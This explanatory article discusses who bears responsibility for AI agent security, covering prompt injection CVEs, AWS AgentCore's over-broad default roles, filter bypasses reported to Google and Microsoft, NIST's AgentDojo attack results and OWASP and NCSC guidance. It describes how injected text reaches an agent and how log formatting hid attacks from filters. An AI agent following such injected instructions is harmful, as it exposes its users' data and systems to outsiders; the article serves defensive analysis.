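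Prompt injection can get a CVE number. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though it fixed the problem on its own servers. VulnCheck's *OpenHarness* (2026) identifies a conventional fault, although its title includes "Prompt Injection". Two commands in OpenHarness, a program for running agents, lacked a restriction on remote use, so outside senders could write text into files that the agent loads as context. A developer can add the missing restriction, but no comparable repair exists for a model that sometimes follows injected instructions, which may be part of the reason vendors are reluctant to create a CVE entry for that weakness.

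The classification matters because security teams use CVE numbers to decide what to fix. Within two days, the Spanish and Croatian databases both listed CVE-2026-18830, a flaw that required no action from customers. The toolkit's roles, which customers had to replace themselves, got a note on a documentation page. A CVE entry would be an awkward way to report a role, since a role has no version number to check and belongs to the customer's account. AWS could instead contact customers whose accounts still have one of these roles.

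### The case for each side

AWS's best argument is that only the customer knows what an agent is for. AWS can't tell whether an agent should be able to read payroll records or restart a production server. If the default role is too narrow, the developer's first experiment fails, and many developers would respond by attaching a role with far broader permissions than the default. AWS also documented how credentials reach an agent, and any workload needs some way to obtain them.

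This argument applies well to the imaginary shop, whose own administrator let the agent change permissions, but less well to AgentCore's defaults. The toolkit creates the agent, its memory store, its container repository and its role in one operation, so it has the information needed to limit the role to those resources, whatever the agent is used for. AWS later narrowed the default role, which is good evidence that a narrower one was practical from the start.

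Customers can also argue that most people keep the defaults, particularly those who chose a toolkit because they didn't want to write policies. If so, one change by AWS would protect more agents than a warning that thousands of teams have to find, understand and act on. Nobody has published a count of AgentCore customers who kept the default role in production, so we don't know how large this benefit is. But narrowing the role for new agents seems to have few drawbacks, and I see little reason to give a new agent access to a stranger's conversations.

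AWS has started to do more of the customer's share of prevention. S&P Global (2026) describes Policy Autopilot, an AWS tool that reads an application's code and drafts a policy covering the API calls it finds. The tool suits ordinary software better than an agent with a general command tool, because the agent's calls don't appear in its code. AWS's Greenlight uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026). In both cases the customer still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

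Model makers have been largely absent from these disputes, although better training would protect customers on every platform at once. Their best defence is that nobody knows how to train a model that can't be fooled, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said publicly. That is a fair reason not to demand a guarantee, but makers should still publish how often attacks succeed, because customers need that figure to choose an agent's role and can't easily measure it themselves.

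### Who pays for a broken filter

Companies often pay researchers who report security flaws, and the rules of these reward programmes show which failures a company accepts responsibility for. For example, Google refused to consider the Model Armor bypass that Shah reported. Shah, who works at Amazon but did his study independently, also reported Azure Prompt Shield's failures to Microsoft.

Google has a reasonable case for not paying rewards for filter bypasses alone. A filter makes statistical judgements, and anyone patient enough can find another text that it misses. Paying for each one could cost a lot without improving the filter much. Google's reward programme for AI products does cover some attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, so an injection shown to do either may qualify.

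However, Shah's finding was not limited to one phrase. If ordinary log formatting is enough to hide an attack, the weakness affects anyone using these filters to protect an operations agent, and customers would want to know about it. A vendor that won't pay for such reports should at least publish detection rates for logs and tickets as well as for chat messages.

### What official guidance asks

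The UK's NCSC mainly addresses the people who design systems around a model. It advises them to plan for successful attacks, monitor for suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, and reconsider using a language model at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. For the shop, this could mean no longer letting the agent change permissions unattended.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on testing. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute described attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, developed with human testers, 81%. The AI Safety Institute recommended that evaluators adapt their attacks to each model, allow repeated attempts and report results for each harmful task separately. This advice most helps model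 makers, who can run such tests before a release.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The first entry is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal. Tool misuse and abuse of identity and privilege come next. OWASP asks builders to give agents no more autonomy than the task requires. This would extend least privilege to cover how often an agent may act without human involvement.

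The NCSC and OWASP agree that builders should limit what a hijacked agent can do. NIST's results support them, since a model that resists familiar attacks may fail against new ones. That leaves much of the burden on customers, who usually build the agent. Older guidance puts more of it on providers. In 2023, the NCSC, US agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), and other partners published secure-by-design principles for software makers, which call for products that are safe by default, without extra work by the customer. A provider's setup program that automatically creates an agent role suitable only for testing is hard to reconcile with that principle.

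None of this guidance is law. The NSA's May 2026 information sheet on MCP is also advisory, and a CVE number doesn't oblige anyone to fix the vulnerability. A customer can make some of the advice binding by writing it into a contract, though a small online shop has little chance of negotiating special terms with AWS.

The General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to protect the records of its customers in the EU with security appropriate to the risk, including the risk that an outsider uses the agent to copy them. The cloud provider has a similar duty for the data it processes on the shop's behalf. A model maker that only supplies the model and never handles the shop's data would probably have no such duty, even if its model followed the outsider's instructions.
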